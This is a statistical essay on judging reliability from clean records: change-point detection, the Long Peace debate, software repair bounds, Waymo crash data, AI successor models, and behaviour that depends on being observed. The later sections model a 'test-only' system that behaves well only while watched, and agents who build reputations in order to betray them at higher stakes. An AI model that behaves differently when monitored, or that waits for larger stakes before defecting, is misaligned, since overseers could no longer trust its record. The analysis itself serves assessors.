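| 49 points | 4,080 | 664 | 34 |

The first column of results shows how often she will get a false alarm, and the other two show how long she will wait to detect a real change. Raising the threshold from 25 to 49 makes false alarms seven times rarer and delays detection of a tenfold rise by only 13 trials. But the average wait to detect a doubling increases from 180 trials to 664. The right threshold depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed changes. If a false alarm means a five-minute inspection and a missed change could cause an explosion,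 she should choose a low threshold.

Bayesian change-point detection gives a probability of change instead of an alarm. Adams and MacKay described a widely used version in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007). It tracks the run length, the time since the last change. Each day the run length either grows by one or drops to zero, and the assessor chooses in advance how likely a drop is. For each possible run length, the method forecasts the day's result using only the data since the change it implies, as *Bayesian Online Prediction of Change Points* (2019) explains. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of the run lengths that gave better forecasts.

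Suppose a machine does one job a day and has long failed on 1 job in 100. Its owner thinks this failure rate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing each day, and that the new rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the machine fails today, the probability that its failure rate has recently changed is about 5%. If it fails again tomorrow, that probability rises to 77%, and a third failure in a row raises it to 99.6%.

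The result depends on the assumed rate of change. If the owner had assumed a rate of 1 in 100 per day, the first failure would have raised the probability of a change to 34% instead of 5%. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) treats this rate as a sensitivity setting. With a higher value, the method detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms.

Both methods need some sign of trouble, and a failure-free record may contain none. Suppose a system never fails in its good state, but each day has a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering a bad state, in which it fails about once in 100 days. Even after a long clean record, there is about a 10% chance that the system is already in the bad state and has not yet failed. If the bad state causes a failure only once in 500 days, that chance rises to 50%. An assessor can reduce this uncertainty by monitoring something that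 changes more often than the system fails, such as its temperature or the number of near misses.

### The long peace

Great powers have not gone to war with each other since 1945, or since 1953 if we count the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called this period the "Long Peace" in 1986, and the psychologist Steven Pinker later presented it as part of a broad decline in violence. Researchers still disagree about whether the risk of war has fallen or the world has been lucky.

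If we leave out Korea, the record up to 2026 is 81 years without a great-power war. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3.7% a year, or about one war every 27 years. To tell whether the rate has fallen, we also need to know what it was before. If great-power wars used to start once every 20 years on average, the chance of 81 years without one would be about 2%. If they started once every 40 years, it would be 13%. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, cites the historian Azar Gat's observation that the 19th century had two long spells of great-power peace, though both were shorter than the present one.

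Great-power wars are too rare to support much statistical analysis. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, looked instead at the 95 interstate wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths that began between 1823 and 2003. He counted the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. The figures in the table come from Clauset (2019), *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, a chapter that restates his analysis.

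| Period | Large wars begun | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 10.1 years |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Clauset tested whether an unchanging process could have produced this pattern. He kept each war's real starting date, replaced its size with one picked at random from the 95 historical sizes, and repeated this many times. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a period of at least 64 years with no more than five large wars. Long quiet periods are common in this model because the sizes of wars vary so much. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, wars that exceed a given size are only about 3.4 times as common as wars that exceed ten times that size.

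The 62% is the chance of finding such a quiet period anywhere in the 181 years. If the 24 large wars were scattered at random, the chance that no more than five would begin in the last 64 years is about 10%. The 10% figure is right for someone who had a reason to expect a change around 1940 before seeing what followed, and the 62% for someone who noticed a quiet period and then asked whether it was unusual. Nuclear weapons and the post-war alliances were reasons to expect a change, but Gaddis named the Long Peace only after it had lasted four decades.

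Clauset then asked how much longer the peace would have to last to count as evidence of a change. He extended the simulations into the future and assumed that real large wars would continue at the post-war pace of one every 12.8 years. He found that it would take at least another 100 to 140 years for 95% of the simulated histories to have more large wars than the real one. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. Nautilus quotes him as saying that a model that included where wars were fought, who fought them and why might shorten the wait.

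Clauset says that his analysis can rule out only a dramatic change in the risk, so it does not show that the risk stayed the same. The counts in the table slightly favour a change. If we allow one rate of large wars before 1940 and another after it, the best-fitting pair of rates makes the record about 3.3 times as probable as a single rate does. An observer who began at even odds should therefore be at most 77% confident that the rate changed.

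### Replies to Clauset

Some critics object to counting absolute deaths. Spagat and van Weezel, in *On the decline of war*, argue for dividing battle deaths by world population, which measures the chance that a random person dies in battle. Van Weezel took the same approach in *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) and found that the years after the Second World War were relatively peaceful. He found that a decline was never more likely than no change when he used unadjusted deaths.

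Clauset replies that world population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always produces an apparent decline. Dividing by population also assumes that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. The population-adjusted figure is more useful to someone who wants to know their own risk of dying in battle, but it cannot show that large wars have become less frequent.

Others used statistical methods designed to find change points. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the full range of war sizes instead of concentrating on the largest, and found that 1950 was the most likely date for a change. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, but that the numbers killed before and after still differed clearly.

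Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, did not choose any dates in advance. They first tested existing methods on simulated series of 600 wars with one real change in the middle. Most methods failed to find exactly one change. Only about a third of the changes the best method reported were within eight wars, or roughly three years, of the real one. It also reported many changes when there were none, so they combined it with a second method and had most confidence in changes that both detected.

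In the historical data, Fagan and colleagues found changes around 1910 and 1950, and less clear ones in the 1830s and 1994. This supports the idea that war became less deadly after 1950, but also suggests that the years from 1910 to 1950 were unusually violent. The record of large wars fits that reading, since the average gap between them was 12.8 years after 1940, not much longer than the 10.1 years before 1914. On these figures, the long peace may be mostly a return to 19th-century conditions.

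Spagat and colleagues think the 19th century looks too peaceful in Clauset's data. The data set he used generally includes a war from that period only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It therefore lists no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913 and leaves out the American Civil War. Spagat and colleagues used a newer data set without this requirement, covering 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, and found a large fall in the rate of new wars after 1950.

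This is probably the best statistical evidence against Clauset's view, because it corrects a bias that made a decline harder to see. But the choice of 1950 came partly from earlier studies of many of the same wars, so the test is not fully independent. It also counts many civil and colonial wars, and a fall in their number does not show that great-power war has become less likely. None of these data sets covers the war in Ukraine.

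Measuring war by battle deaths may also exaggerate its decline. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that better military medicine now saves many soldiers who would once have died, so a war of the same intensity produces fewer deaths. Spagat and colleagues accept that this happens, at least in rich countries, but regard it as part of the decline. That is reasonable if the question is how many people die in war, but it does not help in estimating how likely a war is to start.

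Those who think the risk has fallen attribute the decline to causes such as the spread of democracy, trade and peacetime alliances. Spagat and colleagues emphasise the Korean War, in which first North Korea and then the American-led forces tried to take over the other half of the country and failed, with enormous losses. In their view, the great powers learned from this to keep their conflicts limited. Such explanations can justify more confidence than the count of wars alone.

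Clauset points out that the conditions behind the peace could end, since alliances can break up, democracies can become autocracies and trade ties can weaken. If those conditions have a 1% chance of ending each year, the chance that they last another 50 years is about 61%, and the 81 years of peace so far don't raise it.

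## Using an old record after the system or its setting changes

Sometimes an owner knows exactly when a change happened because she made it. For example, a programmer might correct a fault after the control system fails at hour 1,000, or the owner might install an update or move the system to a hotter building when nothing has failed. The old record then comes from a system or setting that is partly different from the current one. Counting all of it as if nothing had changed is often too optimistic, but starting again from zero wastes evidence that may have taken years to collect.

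### Repair after a failure

A good repair makes a system more reliable than its record suggests, because some of the recorded failures came from faults that are now gone. Littlewood and Strigini used a model of this kind of improvement to analyse test data from a command and control system. Programmers tried to fix the cause of each failure, and the model was used to estimate the average time to the next failure.

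| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated average time to next failure | Test time divided by that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total test time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time to failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing one of them improves reliability less.

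Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, used the same idea to derive a worst-case bound. Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate λ, and programmers remove it the first time it causes one. The chance that it is still there after t hours is exp(−λt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is:

λ × exp(−λt)

A fault with a large λ has almost certainly been found, and one with a tiny λ hardly matters. The contribution is largest when λ is 1/t, and it is then 1/(e × t), where e is about 2.718. If the program started with N faults, its expected failure rate after t hours is therefore at most:

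N/(e × t)

N is the number of faults present at the start, including any that programmers have since removed. A program that began with ten faults and has run for 1,000 hours has an expected failure rate of no more than about 1 in 270 per hour. It would have to run for about 42 years to bring that bound down to 1 in 100,000 per hour.

Engineers can calculate the bound without failure data. They need only an estimate of N, which they might base on the length of the program. Under the bound, test time multiplied by the failure rate cannot exceed N/e, so the ratio of 70 in Littlewood and Strigini's last row implies that the program started with at least 190 faults and still had at least 60 after 130 failures.

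Bishop and Bloomfield's worst case requires every fault to have the same failure rate. Faults in real programs have different rates, and if these are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the bound is too pessimistic by a factor of about four. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* extends the theory to the chance that a program survives a further period, including when the program probably has no fault. With a 10% chance of one fault and a 90% chance of none, the extended theory gives almost the same forecast for the control system as the earlier worst-case calculation.

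### When the repair is bad

The bound assumes steady use of the program and an immediate, perfect repair after every failure. If programmers need three failures to work out the cause of each fault, the bound triples. If a repair introduces a new fault, that fault has had no time to cause a failure. It could be adding as much as 1 in 27 per hour to the expected failure rate ten hours after the repair, but no more than about 1 in 2,700 per hour after 1,000 hours.

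A bad repair therefore changes the bound little in the long run, but there is almost no guarantee for the first few hours. Bishop and Bloomfield checked the theory against an experiment on programs with 31 known faults. Most intervals between failures were longer than the bound predicted. The one that was much shorter was due to a fault that a correction had introduced.

Littlewood and Strigini are more worried about bad repairs, because a bad repair could make a system worse by any amount. They think the only way to become confident in a repair to a safety-critical program is to run the program for a long time without seeing a failure that the repair caused. They also cite evidence that the reliability of some large systems eventually levels off, because each new fix is as likely to do harm as good.

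It is cautious to leave a repaired failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing, as described earlier, but only if the repair did no harm. If it might have done harm, the owner needs some new failure-free hours before she can rely on the old ones.

### No worse than the existing system

Regulators often let a new product rely on the record of an old one. In the United States, the maker of a new medical device can get simplified approval by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. French railway law requires that a system be at least as safe after a change as before it. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, asked how much confidence in a new system can be drawn from the belief that it is at least as good as the old one.

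Littlewood and colleagues apply conservative Bayesian inference jointly to two beliefs that an assessor must supply, one about the old system and one about how the new system compares with it. For example, she might be 99% confident that the old system fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, and 90% confident that the new one fails no more often than the old.

Before any tests, she allows a 1% chance that the old system was worse than she thought and a 10% chance that the new one is worse than the old. In the worst case, these two possibilities never occur together, and the new system always fails if either is true. The chance of failure on the first demand is then their sum, about 11%, or 1 in 9. The table shows how this chance changes as the new system passes tests, with Laplace's rule for comparison.

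| Clean tests of the new system | Laplace's rule, ignoring the old system | With the two beliefs | With the two beliefs and a 50% chance that the old system has no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 9 |
| 10 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 195 | 1 in 213 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,002 | 1 in 960 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,002 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 27,000 |

The old system's record helps most when the new system has had few tests. After ten clean tests, the forecast chance of failure is 16 times lower than Laplace's, but by 1,000 tests there is no advantage. The forecast then stays at 1 in 1,000, the assessor's limit for the old system, because the new system may be no better than the old one.

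As with a single system, allowing for the possibility of no fault removes the limit, but here the assessor must also be confident enough in two beliefs, that the old system has no fault and that the new one is no worse, to guarantee some chance that both are true. If she gives the old system a 50% chance of being fault-free and is 90% confident that the new one is no worse, there is at least a 40% chance that neither has a fault. If she were only 50% confident that the new system was no worse, there might be no chance that both beliefs were true, and the limit would return. Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious figure for an ordinary bug fix, on the grounds that fixes help more often than they harm.

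Littlewood and colleagues show that giving a new system the old one's prior, meaning the assessor's initial beliefs about its failure rate, is too optimistic even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. Suppose the old system might have failed on 1 demand in 100. A system that bad would almost certainly fail during 1,000 tests, but a better one that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing them all. An improvement can therefore turn a bad system that would fail the tests into a mediocre one that passes them. In one of their examples, 100,000 clean tests support a worst-case forecast of 1 failure in 38,000, whereas using the old system's prior gives 1 in 112,000.

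It is also hard to know that a new system is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues point out that replacing a part with a more reliable one can make the whole system less reliable. This happens if the part's specification was wrong about what the system needed, because the new part follows the faulty specification more consistently.

### The same system in a new setting

The argument applies equally to one system in two settings, where the assessor has to believe that the new setting is no harder than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a guidance unit from Ariane 4. Its engineers wrongly believed that the new rocket would be no more demanding on the unit.

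*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* considers a milder case, a self-driving car that has driven in one city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. For each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 traffic situations. She is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because bad conditions such as rain or darkness make up 9% of situations in summer and 14% in winter. She wants to know whether the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 situations.

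After 200 clean summer situations and no winter record, her worst-case confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter situations raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more clean summer situations would in this example. Further winter driving would add less and less, because her confidence approaches a limit set by her initial beliefs.

The exchange rate depends on that 90%, which is not easy to justify. A summer with less rain may have more children on bicycles, and a count of bad-weather situations would miss them. The argument also works only for a move from winter to summer. If the car had started in summer, the same figures would give the assessor no reason to think winter was at least as safe.

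Sometimes an assessor can instead adjust for a change in the mixture of conditions. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo consider systems tested on a different mixture of demands from the one they meet in use. Suppose a car has made 1,000 clean trips, 100 of them at night, and half of its future trips will be at night. By the rule of three, it could fail on as many as 3% of night trips, so the bound on its future failure rate is 1.5% instead of 0.3%. If the record contains no trips in snow, and 5% of future trips will be in snow, no number of clean trips in other conditions can bring the bound below 5%.

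This adjustment requires a record of the conditions of each trip. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a log that stores the software version and driving conditions with every decision by a car's safety monitor, and separates false alarms from missed hazards. A log that shows only the total number of failures can make a monitor look safer than it is, even to a cautious assessor.

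### Self-driving cars

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. This figure is the rule of three applied to the US death rate at the time, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014.

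Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now driven almost that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those expected from human drivers on similar streets. By its figures, human drivers would have had about 1,020 crashes that injured someone, and Waymo's cars had about 180. For crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, the figures are about 58 for human drivers and three for Waymo.

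Three crashes is a small count, so luck could have affected Waymo's rate of serious crashes. But even the 95% upper bound on that rate is about a seventh of the human rate, which is too large a difference for luck to explain.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's comparison groups them with serious injuries. If none of the three serious crashes was fatal, the upper bound on the rate of fatal crashes is 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human death rate. If one was fatal, the bound is 1.7, and if two were, it is 2.3. The national death rate is also a poor standard for city taxis, because it includes motorways and country roads.

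The peer-reviewed studies cover fewer miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the first, which found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles than human drivers would have had. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the 2025 study's main result as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. But at the national death rate, average human drivers would have had about an even chance of covering 56.7 million miles without a death. Even a record with no deaths over that distance would leave the upper bound on Waymo's death rate at about four times the human rate.

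Waymo's researchers have an interest in the result, so independent studies are useful. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. IIHS had to judge which crashes to include, because companies report scrapes that a human driver would ignore. It counted only 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars.

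Insurance claims provide a third kind of evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury. The three sources broadly agree, so the reduction in injuries is well supported.

Fewer injuries are a reason to expect fewer deaths as well, since many of the crashes that injure people could have killed them. This assumes that the same kinds of crash cause both. A rare fault that makes a car drive at full speed into a stopped lorry would barely change the number of injuries but could cause most of the deaths.

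### Pooling miles from different cities

Waymo's total combines Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. For minor injuries, each area has enough miles to be judged mostly on its own record. Waymo's injury crash rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. If the true rate were the same in all five areas, differences at least this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. Human drivers' rates vary much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

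Serious crashes are so rare that Waymo's Atlanta record alone provides little evidence about them. By March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 5.4 million miles there, over which human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injuries. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had none, but human drivers would have had about a 30% chance of doing equally well. Anyone who believes that the cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta is relying mainly on data from other cities.

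The similar injury rates make that a fair assumption for Atlanta. They support it less for a city with long, snowy winters, because none of the five cities has such winters. Waymo's comparison also leaves motorways out of the human figures, so it cannot show how the cars compare with human drivers at motorway speeds.

IIHS found larger differences between cities when it counted all police-reportable crashes. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. A single overall percentage would therefore poorly predict the number of minor crashes in a new city.

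### Updates and recalls

The 271.3 million miles also combine many versions of the software. A strict assessor would restart the count after every update that might have changed the chance of a fatal crash. Waymo's cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week, so a single version would need about 16 months without a death to reach 275 million miles. If such updates come more often than that, no version will reach that total.

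Serious injuries are easier to assess than deaths. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, the rule of three requires about 14 million miles without a serious crash, which the fleet drives in less than a month. An assessor can therefore check each major version separately for serious injuries, but has to pool several versions to learn anything about deaths.

Pooling the old and new records is safer if the more common kinds of crash show no sign of change. The difference between Waymo's March and June 2026 totals is roughly 30 injury crashes over the latest 50 million miles, compared with about 35 expected at the earlier rate. The updates in that period don't seem to have made injuries more common, though a new fault that rarely injures anyone would not show up in this comparison.

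A bad update is more dangerous than a bad human driver because it can reach every car at once, so staged deployment is as useful for updates as it is for new aircraft.

A recall raises the opposite question, whether old failures should still count after the company has fixed their cause. For common events, the answer makes little difference. Suppose a recall corrects a fault that caused 20 of Waymo's 180 or so injury crashes. Removing them lowers the rate from 0.67 per million miles to about 0.60, and both figures are far below the human rate. But if the record contained a single fatal crash and the recall addressed its cause, removing it would lower the upper bound from 1.7 per 100 million miles to 1.1, which would be enough to change the conclusion. And if the assessor removed every death after its cause had been fixed, the record would always be free of deaths. She should therefore ask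 for evidence that the repair works before removing a fatal crash.

Other companies' records support even less, because American companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily.

### AI models and their predecessors

AI developers often replace a model within months, so each new model enters service with a short record of its own. A company that has used a model for a year without serious trouble will want to know whether that year is evidence that its successor is reliable. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* treats retraining a model as a change of context, but its method so far covers only changes in operating conditions. The best guide available is probably the argument that a new system is no worse than the old one, but AI models meet the requirements of that argument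 poorly.

The company must first believe that the new model is no worse in the respect that matters. Higher scores on general tests do not show this, because a model can get better at mathematics while becoming more likely to invent a legal citation. Littlewood and Strigini think step-by-step improvement is convincing only if each step is small and engineers understand how every part affects the whole. Retraining can change a model's response to any input, so engineers may have no part they can safely assume is unchanged.

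A good record for the whole family of models does not show that a new model will be acceptable. Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, so it is hard to say whether the new model belongs with the old ones. Even if it does, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 7 chance that a sixth model is not acceptable after five that were.

The setting usually changes too, because people give a more capable model harder work and more freedom. Suppose the old model drafted emails for an employee to check, and the new one sends them itself. The old record contains no unchecked emails, so it cannot show how often they would do harm. Similarly, if the old model could not write working code to break into a computer, the absence of break-ins is no evidence about whether a successor that can write such code would use it. An agent that keeps memories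 of its work may also change between updates.

A predecessor's record is most useful when the new model does the same job under the same conditions. The company can then replay old requests and compare the answers. Suppose the old model handled a million requests without a serious error, and the new one gives an equivalent answer to 99% of them, so staff need to check only the other 10,000. If they find no serious errors, the new model has in effect passed the same million trials.

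Replaying recorded inputs through the new model works for single requests, such as sorting invoices, but not for long conversations, where each customer message depends on the model's previous answers. If the new model replies differently at the second step, the rest of the old conversation no longer shows what the customer would have said next.

The company can also learn about the old record by giving the old model any request on which the new one makes a serious error in service. If the old model makes the same error, its clean year shows only that no customer had made that request.

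## When good behaviour depends on being observed

A record can mislead even when neither the system nor its setting has changed. For example, a driver who keeps to the speed limit only where there are cameras will have a spotless camera record, however many years it covers.

Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more probable under the first. Suppose a company tests a new system and considers three possibilities. There is an 80% chance that the system is reliable, meaning that it never fails. There is a 15% chance that it is careless, meaning that it fails on 1% of trials wherever it runs. There is a 5% chance that it is test-only, meaning that it never fails while the company is watching but fails on 10% of trials in ordinary use.

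| Clean trials under observation | Reliable | Careless | Test-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 100 | 88.4% | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| 500 | 94.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| 5,000 | 94.1% | Practically zero | 5.9% |

A careless system has only a 0.7% chance of passing 500 trials, so the record nearly rules it out. A test-only system is as certain to pass as a reliable one, so the odds between them remain 16 to 1 in favour of the reliable one. The test-only probability rises slightly because the two share the probability that the careless system loses. If the company screened 1,000 systems in these proportions, about 851 would pass, and 50 of them would be test-only.

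The 500 trials lower the chance of failure in the next test from about 0.15% to about 0.0012%, but they lower the chance of failure in the next trial in ordinary use only from 0.65% to 0.59%.

### Goodman's "grue"

In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave this problem a general logical form. He defined an object as "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a certain date, say 1 January 2050, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two laws give different predictions for every emerald that people first examine from that date on. "Test-only" has the same structure, with the presence of an observer in place of the date.

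Goodman introduced a second word, "bleen", to answer the obvious objection that "grue" is an artificial word with a date hidden in it. Something is bleen if it is blue and observed before 2050, or green and not observed before then. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", which they would explain as "grue if observed before 2050, and otherwise bleen".

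Goodman's own solution was to rely on words that have long been used in predictions, which favours "green" over "grue". This describes how people choose between the two laws, but it doesn't explain why the choice should lead to true predictions. The philosopher W. V. Quine appealed instead to natural kinds, arguing that green things really resemble one another in a way that grue things do not.

The philosopher Frank Jackson gives the most useful reply for someone judging a record. Every lobster on a restaurant plate is red, but that is no evidence that lobsters in the sea are red, because the ones on plates would not be red if nobody had cooked them. An emerald, as far as we know, would be green whether or not anyone examined it. So an assessor should ask whether the trials in the record would have gone the same way if nobody had been watching.

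The assessor can't answer that question from the record alone, so she has to rely on what she knows about the system. We know of no way that looking at an emerald could affect its colour, so "grue" deserves a tiny prior. A driver, by contrast, can see a speed camera and has a reason to slow down for it. Machines can also be built to behave differently when observed. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and fully controlled their pollution only during the test.

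### When pretence pays

People adjust to being watched when they benefit from doing so, and economists have worked out when that is. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) consider a chain of shops that faces a possible rival in each of a series of towns. The chain earns 2 in any town where the rival stays out. If the rival opens a shop, the chain can share the market and earn nothing, or start a price war and lose 1. The rival gains 0.5 from sharing and loses 0.5 in a price war.

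The economist Reinhard Selten pointed out that threats of a price war should not work here. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market. The rival in the second-last town can see that a price war there would therefore achieve nothing, so it opens too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

Kreps and Wilson changed one assumption. In their model, the rivals believe there is a small probability that the chain is tough, meaning that it gains from a price war and will always fight. An ordinary chain then has a reason to act tough. The same reasoning applies to a reputation for good behaviour, such as honesty or kindness.

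The table follows one of their examples, in which the rivals begin with a 10% probability that the chain is tough.

| Towns left, including this one | Chance that an ordinary chain fights | Probability that the chain is tough, before a fight | After a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 78% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 33% | 10% | 25% |
| 2 | 33% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 100% |

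With four or more towns left, rivals expect a fight and stay out, so the top two rows describe what would happen if a rival opened by mistake. If there were 100 towns and the chain had to fight in each of the first 90, the probability that it is tough would still be 10%, because an ordinary chain would have fought in all of them too. A fight is evidence of toughness only near the end, when an ordinary chain has less to gain from its reputation, and it is proof only in the last town.

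Even very slight doubt can produce this effect. With the same payoffs, a 1 in 1,000 probability that the chain is tough is enough to keep rivals out whenever more than ten towns remain.

### The largest temptation

A person may also reach a point where they gain more by betraying a good reputation than by keeping it. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. That person can show reliability only through actions, and in some situations benefits from exploiting the reputation those actions have built. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, apply this to politics, where an enemy has a reason to act like a friend as long as this brings better opportunities later.

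Suppose a charity pays its treasurer £40,000 a year, she will retire in ten years, and any theft would certainly be discovered and lead to her dismissal. Ignoring other punishments, a dishonest treasurer who cares only about money would not steal any sum below £400,000, the pay she would lose. A clean record with the petty cash is then no evidence of honesty, because a dishonest treasurer would have left it alone too. This limit falls to £40,000 one year before she retires. If a theft has only a 10% chance of being discovered, the limit is a tenth as high throughout.

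The charity should therefore compare the most she could have gained by stealing with what she stood to lose. If the gain never exceeded the loss, a dishonest treasurer would have acted the same way as an honest one throughout, so her record may be useless for deciding whether to let her handle £1 million alone.

Raising the stakes gradually does not solve this problem. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models an adviser who repeatedly informs a decision-maker without knowing whether the decision-maker shares the adviser's aims or has a hidden bias. In the model, if the possible bias is large and the decision-maker starts with a poor reputation, the best arrangement for everyone starts with small stakes and raises them. A biased decision-maker then often makes unbiased decisions early on, to keep receiving good advice when the stakes are higher. Each unbiased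 decision raises the adviser's trust a little, even though some come from biased decision-makers who are waiting for the stakes to rise.

Staged deployment has the same weakness. It works for an aircraft because a fault causes crashes at the same rate whatever the airline plans to do next. A person who can look ahead may behave well in the early stages because they expect a much larger one later.

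### Reputations that wear away

Observers usually see results rather than conduct, and results depend partly on luck. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that nobody can keep up a false reputation for ever in these conditions. They compare a player who always acts in a fixed way with an ordinary player who does whatever serves their interests best. If the ordinary player would not choose the fixed conduct without a reputation to protect, observers will almost certainly learn eventually which player they face.

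Suppose 10% of a baker's loaves turn out badly with good flour and 20% with cheap flour, and customers are 99.9% sure that he always uses good flour rather than always cheap. One bad loaf lowers their confidence only to 99.8%, so he loses almost nothing by using cheap flour today. He can reason the same way on many other days. Each lapse is too small for customers to notice, but they eventually learn what he is doing from the share of bad loaves.

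"Eventually" can be a long time. If the baker uses cheap flour one day in ten, 11% of his loaves turn out badly instead of 10%. Customers who begin 99.9% sure that he never cheats, and who weigh the evidence from one loaf a day, would need about 35 years on average to think it as likely as not that he cheats this often. Cripps and colleagues make no claim about how long customers take to find out, and they accept that a reputation can be very profitable in the short run.

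The proof also assumes that the observers' evidence depends on the conduct in question. If the baker uses cheap flour only in loaves for export, and his local customers never hear about those loaves, they won't find out however long they wait.

With perfect observation, however, a false reputation can last indefinitely. If customers could see every sack of flour, a single lapse would end the baker's reputation, so he might never risk one. They would get good bread for as long as they kept watching, but would not learn whether he was honest.

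### Copying a skilled record

An investment manager can report every result and still hide a risk behind an excellent record. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how a manager with no skill can match the returns of a skilled one for years. Hedge funds often publish their gains and losses but not how they made them, so the unskilled manager needs to copy only the gains.

Suppose a fund manager has $100 million and wants to beat a safe investment by 10% this year. He sells a kind of insurance that pays $110 million if a certain stock market event happens. The event has a chance of at most 1 in 11, and buyers pay him $10 million, so he now has $110 million. If the event does not happen, he has beaten the safe investment by 10%. If it does, he pays out everything and the fund is gone, so on average he has added nothing.

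A mimic who aims for an extra 10% a year has at least a 1/1.1^10, or about 38.6%, chance of lasting ten years. A skilled manager who reliably earns an extra 10% is certain to produce the same record, so the record is only about 2.6 times as likely to come from a given skilled manager as from a given mimic. If one manager in ten is skilled and the rest are mimics, a manager with this record has only a 22% chance of being skilled. The record would have to run for about 31 years to be 20 times as likely under skill. Smaller gains are even harder to judge, because a mimic who aims for an extra 2% a year has an 82% chance of lasting ten years.

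Mimicry also pays well. Foster and Young calculate that the mimic would expect to earn more than $40 million in fees over ten years, and a skilled manager more than $80 million, under a common contract that charges 2% of the fund and 20% of its excess returns.

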